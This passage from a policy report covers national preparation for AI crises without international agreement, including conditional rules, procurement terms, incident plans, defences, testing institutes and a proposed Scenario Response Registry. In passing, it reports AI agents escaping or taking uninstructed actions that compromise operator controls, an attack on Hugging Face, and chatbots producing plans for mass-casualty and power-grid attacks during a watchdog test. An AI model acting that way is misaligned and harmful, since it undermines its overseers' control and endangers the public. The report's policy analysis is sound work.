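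A government can also tie a rule to what other countries do. Before the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, the EU promised to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments. It never raised the target to 30%, but the 20% target still applied. An AI law could likewise require a 30-day test before release and lengthen it to 60 days once a rival country adopted the same test. In the assurance game, such a clause lets a country promise restraint without holding back alone.

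Clauses that relax a rule are more dangerous. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This is understandable for a company, because its caution achieves less if a careless competitor takes its customers. But if two countries had such clauses, one mistaken report of cheating could lead both to drop their safeguards.

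A government can limit this danger by including minimum requirements in its rule that never relax. These should cover laboratory security and containment during testing, which help even if no other country adopts them. Limits on publishing model weights are better suited to a conditional clause.

### Buying power and market access

A government can attach conditions to its purchases without a treaty, and often without a new law. Since 2011, the United States has run a common security assessment, FedRAMP, for cloud services that federal agencies use. A similar scheme could require any AI company that sells to a ministry to pass a dangerous-capability test and report incidents. Such conditions do not bind a developer that does not want the contract, and a large company may decide that a small country's contracts are not worth the effort of complying.

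Conditions on market access reach more companies. Since January 2026, the EU has charged importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. This gives foreign governments a reason to adopt their own carbon price and keep the money. An AI law could similarly charge developers for an inspection before release and waive the charge for models that had passed an equivalent test at home. This works best in a market that companies are unwilling to leave, because they may withhold their products from other markets.

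### Incident plans and emergency contacts

The United States has had a National Cyber Incident Response Plan since 2016. Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* describes a draft update that grades incidents on six levels, from "white", for an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to "black", for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. The plan is designed for attacks on computer systems, but an AI agent can also cause trouble by moving money or operating machinery without permission.

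In October 2026, three American agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents. It advises these companies to restrict agents' internet access, rehearse for emergencies, build ways to stop an agent quickly and notify the government. It also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The July attack on Hugging Face would count, but an agent hijacked by a hacker would not, because the definition treats the hacker's commands as instructions.

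This is more precise than anything the United States and China have published about their incident channel. But the practices are voluntary, and the agencies left severity scores for future work, so companies can still disagree about whether an escape is serious enough to report.

Officials also need legal powers and emergency contacts in place before a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, argues that a crisis could lead to the global coordination that ordinary diplomacy has failed to produce. It proposes emergency powers, such as demanding data from a company or temporarily restricting a system, that would start automatically under conditions defined in advance. Courts and transparency rules would limit these powers, because a government could otherwise declare an AI emergency to silence its critics.

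The paper also recommends drafting treaties before anyone is ready to sign them. American officials had a draft agreement on hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. Negotiators could prepare a short text on AI-designed pathogens and propose it when an accident changed politicians' minds. The text would have to fit the accident, so the paper suggests drafting it in modules.

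Many countries are much better at monitoring AI risks than at responding to emergencies. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only around 40% had them for emergency response and recovery. About a quarter had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. The assessment would miss secret plans, but a secret emergency contact is of little use to foreign officials who need to reach it.

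### Defences that work whatever other states do

Some defences protect a country no matter who built the dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues sort them into four functions, and the table gives some of their examples.

| Function | Against cyberattacks | Against biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Stronger logins and regular searches for weaknesses | Screening of DNA orders |
| Absorb | Separated networks and backup systems | Early detection, contact tracing and quarantine |
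| Recover | Offline copies of important data | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment |
| Adapt | Rewards for better security and for reporting incidents | Stronger international rules on biosecurity |

A government can do nearly all of this alone. The clearest exceptions are DNA screening, which also needs foreign suppliers to take part, and international rules on biosecurity.

Simple precautions can help protect infrastructure. When hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. A power company that keeps enough trained staff to do this is better protected against a human hacker, an escaped AI agent and an ordinary software failure.

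AI can also help with defence. Two British pilot projects used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). The government is extending the programme, planning for incidents that involve AI agents and considering how companies should report near misses. Britain already needs these measures. In late November, hackers attacked its work and pensions ministry, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that there was evidence AI had assisted them (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then advised people to open a second bank account in case of such attacks (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026).

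Local emergency services need to prepare too. In *GAO*, an article for firefighters, Carey (2026) reports that four major chatbots produced plans for mass-casualty attacks and attacks on the power grid when an American government watchdog tested them. Fire services can train for such attacks without knowing whether the chatbots' plans would work.

Defence gets little money compared with AI development. By February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting society's essential systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. Bengio and colleagues explain that the benefits of defence are spread so widely that no single company has much reason to pay for it. Governments will probably have to pay for much of it themselves or make companies contribute.

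### In-house testing

A government that cannot test models has to rely on what companies and other governments tell it. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compares the problem with Britain's early factory laws, which achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, initially with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The AI Security Institute has more than a hundred technical experts, but AI changes much faster than cotton spinning did.

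Expertise also gives a country influence. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) observes that the institute keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, but that its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow. The institute depends heavily on developers' cooperation, and the White House's brief request to keep new models from British testers showed how easily that cooperation can stop. A legal right to test any model sold in the country would help, though it would not cover models that a company keeps to itself.

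Governments can also lose this capacity. The Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that the United States must start rebuilding its expertise now. Adjustable rules are particularly vulnerable to this loss because someone in government has to notice when they need adjusting.

### The argument for starting locally

Mengesha, who also led the study of government abilities, argues that AI companies' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and leave a "coordination gap" over what everyone should do when prevention fails. A developer may know when it would stop releasing a model, but not what its cloud provider, the electricity company or the government would do next. They might not discuss this until a crisis.

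The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, or SRR. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a set of possible crises.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
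4. The participants rehearse the crises, and the panel updates the set after each exercise or real incident.

Suppose a developer's plan relies on its cloud provider to cut off an escaped model within an hour, but the provider plans to wait for a court order. Each plan looks sensible alone, so only someone who reads both would notice the conflict. The scenarios could be widely available, but access to the plans would be restricted because they might help an attacker.

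A government could reward good plans with eligibility for public contracts, access to public computing power or lighter regulation. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would discourage empty promises, but it would also give the company a reason to define the trigger so narrowly that it would rarely be met. The authority should therefore be able to reject a trigger.

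Mengesha thinks a global registry is unrealistic because governments that distrust each other would have to share an understanding of the threat, adopt uniform standards and accept binding enforcement. Preparation should begin within one country, between two friendly countries such as the United States and Britain, or in one industry. These smaller registries would use compatible procedures so that they could join up later. A basic registry needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises.

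The argument draws partly on experiments about climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. A registry would help with one cause of such failures by showing what others intend to do, but it would not show how much safety is enough. Companies and governments could therefore read each other's plans and still do too little.

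Mengesha admits several other weaknesses. The scenarios might be too narrow to include the crisis that comes, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them. Participants might feel safe because they have filed a plan, or file one they have neither the means nor the intention to follow. Companies might try to keep awkward threats out of the scenarios, while government agencies might add threats to increase their own power. Unannounced exercises would expose some of the empty plans. The danger of a badly chosen scenario, which the influenza plans illustrate, is harder to remove.

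### What different countries can do

The United States and China have frontier developers, so they can inspect laboratories on their own territory, require companies to contain agents during testing and stop a dangerous release. They can also do the most to protect other countries, because the response in the first hours after an agent escapes may depend on the developer's own government. If either does only one thing without an agreement, it should secure its laboratories.

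A middle power such as Britain, Canada or Japan cannot control most of the models its people use. It can, however, build a testing institute, protect its infrastructure, attach conditions to its contracts and join similar countries in negotiating access to models. At the UN Global Dialogue, Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House says this could include shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Such work cannot bind the United States or China, but it would let middle powers understand each other's warnings.

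A poor country should probably not begin with a testing institute, which would compete with hospitals and schools for money and skilled staff. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that any government start with two cheap steps, choosing a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking which companies and foreign regulators it could call. Disease surveillance, offline backups and manual controls are useful even if AI never causes a crisis. The country could rely on published test results and share testing specialists with its neighbours.

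The World Internet Conference found that the poorer countries in its assessment were particularly weak in technical testing. It suggested starting by building institutions, taking part in international bodies and sharing knowledge. Only three of the 24 countries had low or lower-middle incomes, so the finding provides little evidence about other poor countries. Richer countries have a selfish reason to help, because an outbreak that a poor country detects late can reach them too.

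### Whether preparing could backfire

Planning for a failure to agree might make that failure more likely. A rival could think new defences mean that a government has given up on agreement or intends to race. Politicians might also feel less pressure to negotiate once they had a plan. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argue that the world urgently needs an international AI agency. Spending money and attention on national plans could delay one.

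The games described earlier support both sides of this dispute. In the assurance game, defences can make agreement easier by reducing what a country loses if it holds back while the other races. But they can also make racing more attractive. Suppose that if either country races, each faces an expected loss of 1.5 from a shared catastrophe, which is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If better defences cut that loss to 0.8, each country again does better by racing, whatever the other does. Governments should therefore be open about what their defences can't stop.

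Britain is preparing and negotiating at the same time. On 30 November, Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants an agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester next November. Preparation and negotiation can share staff and evidence. A country that has rehearsed an AI emergency will also know better what it needs to ask of other governments.

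A more serious objection is that defences may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of how well these measures work against AI, and cite a study suggesting that biological attackers currently have the advantage over defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control crises required 12 of the 13 rated abilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail.

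Suppose that, in the regret table, every policy without an agreement ends in the same catastrophe, with a loss of 100. The adjustable rule still has the smallest maximum regret, but each percentage point added to the chance of a deep agreement now reduces the expected loss by about one unit. Five extra points would outweigh every other difference in the table. A government that expects catastrophe without an agreement should still prepare for smaller disasters, but put most of its effort into reaching an agreement and developing the verification it would need.

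Lobbyists can also weaken an adjustable rule. A company that could not stop a law in parliament may find it easier to persuade a regulator to raise a threshold two years later, when fewer people are watching. If this weakened the rule enough to raise its cost without an agreement from 5 to 9, its largest regret would be 5, compared with 4 for the fixed rule, and the fixed rule would be the safer choice.

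Legislators can make regulators less likely to weaken a safety rule under pressure from companies. They can set the rule's purpose and minimum requirements in law and let regulators change only the tests and thresholds. They can also require the regulator to publish its evidence and the names of those who asked for a change, and make the rule easier to tighten than to loosen. A country whose regulators often go on to work for the companies they supervise might still do better with a fixed rule, even if parts of it soon go out of date.
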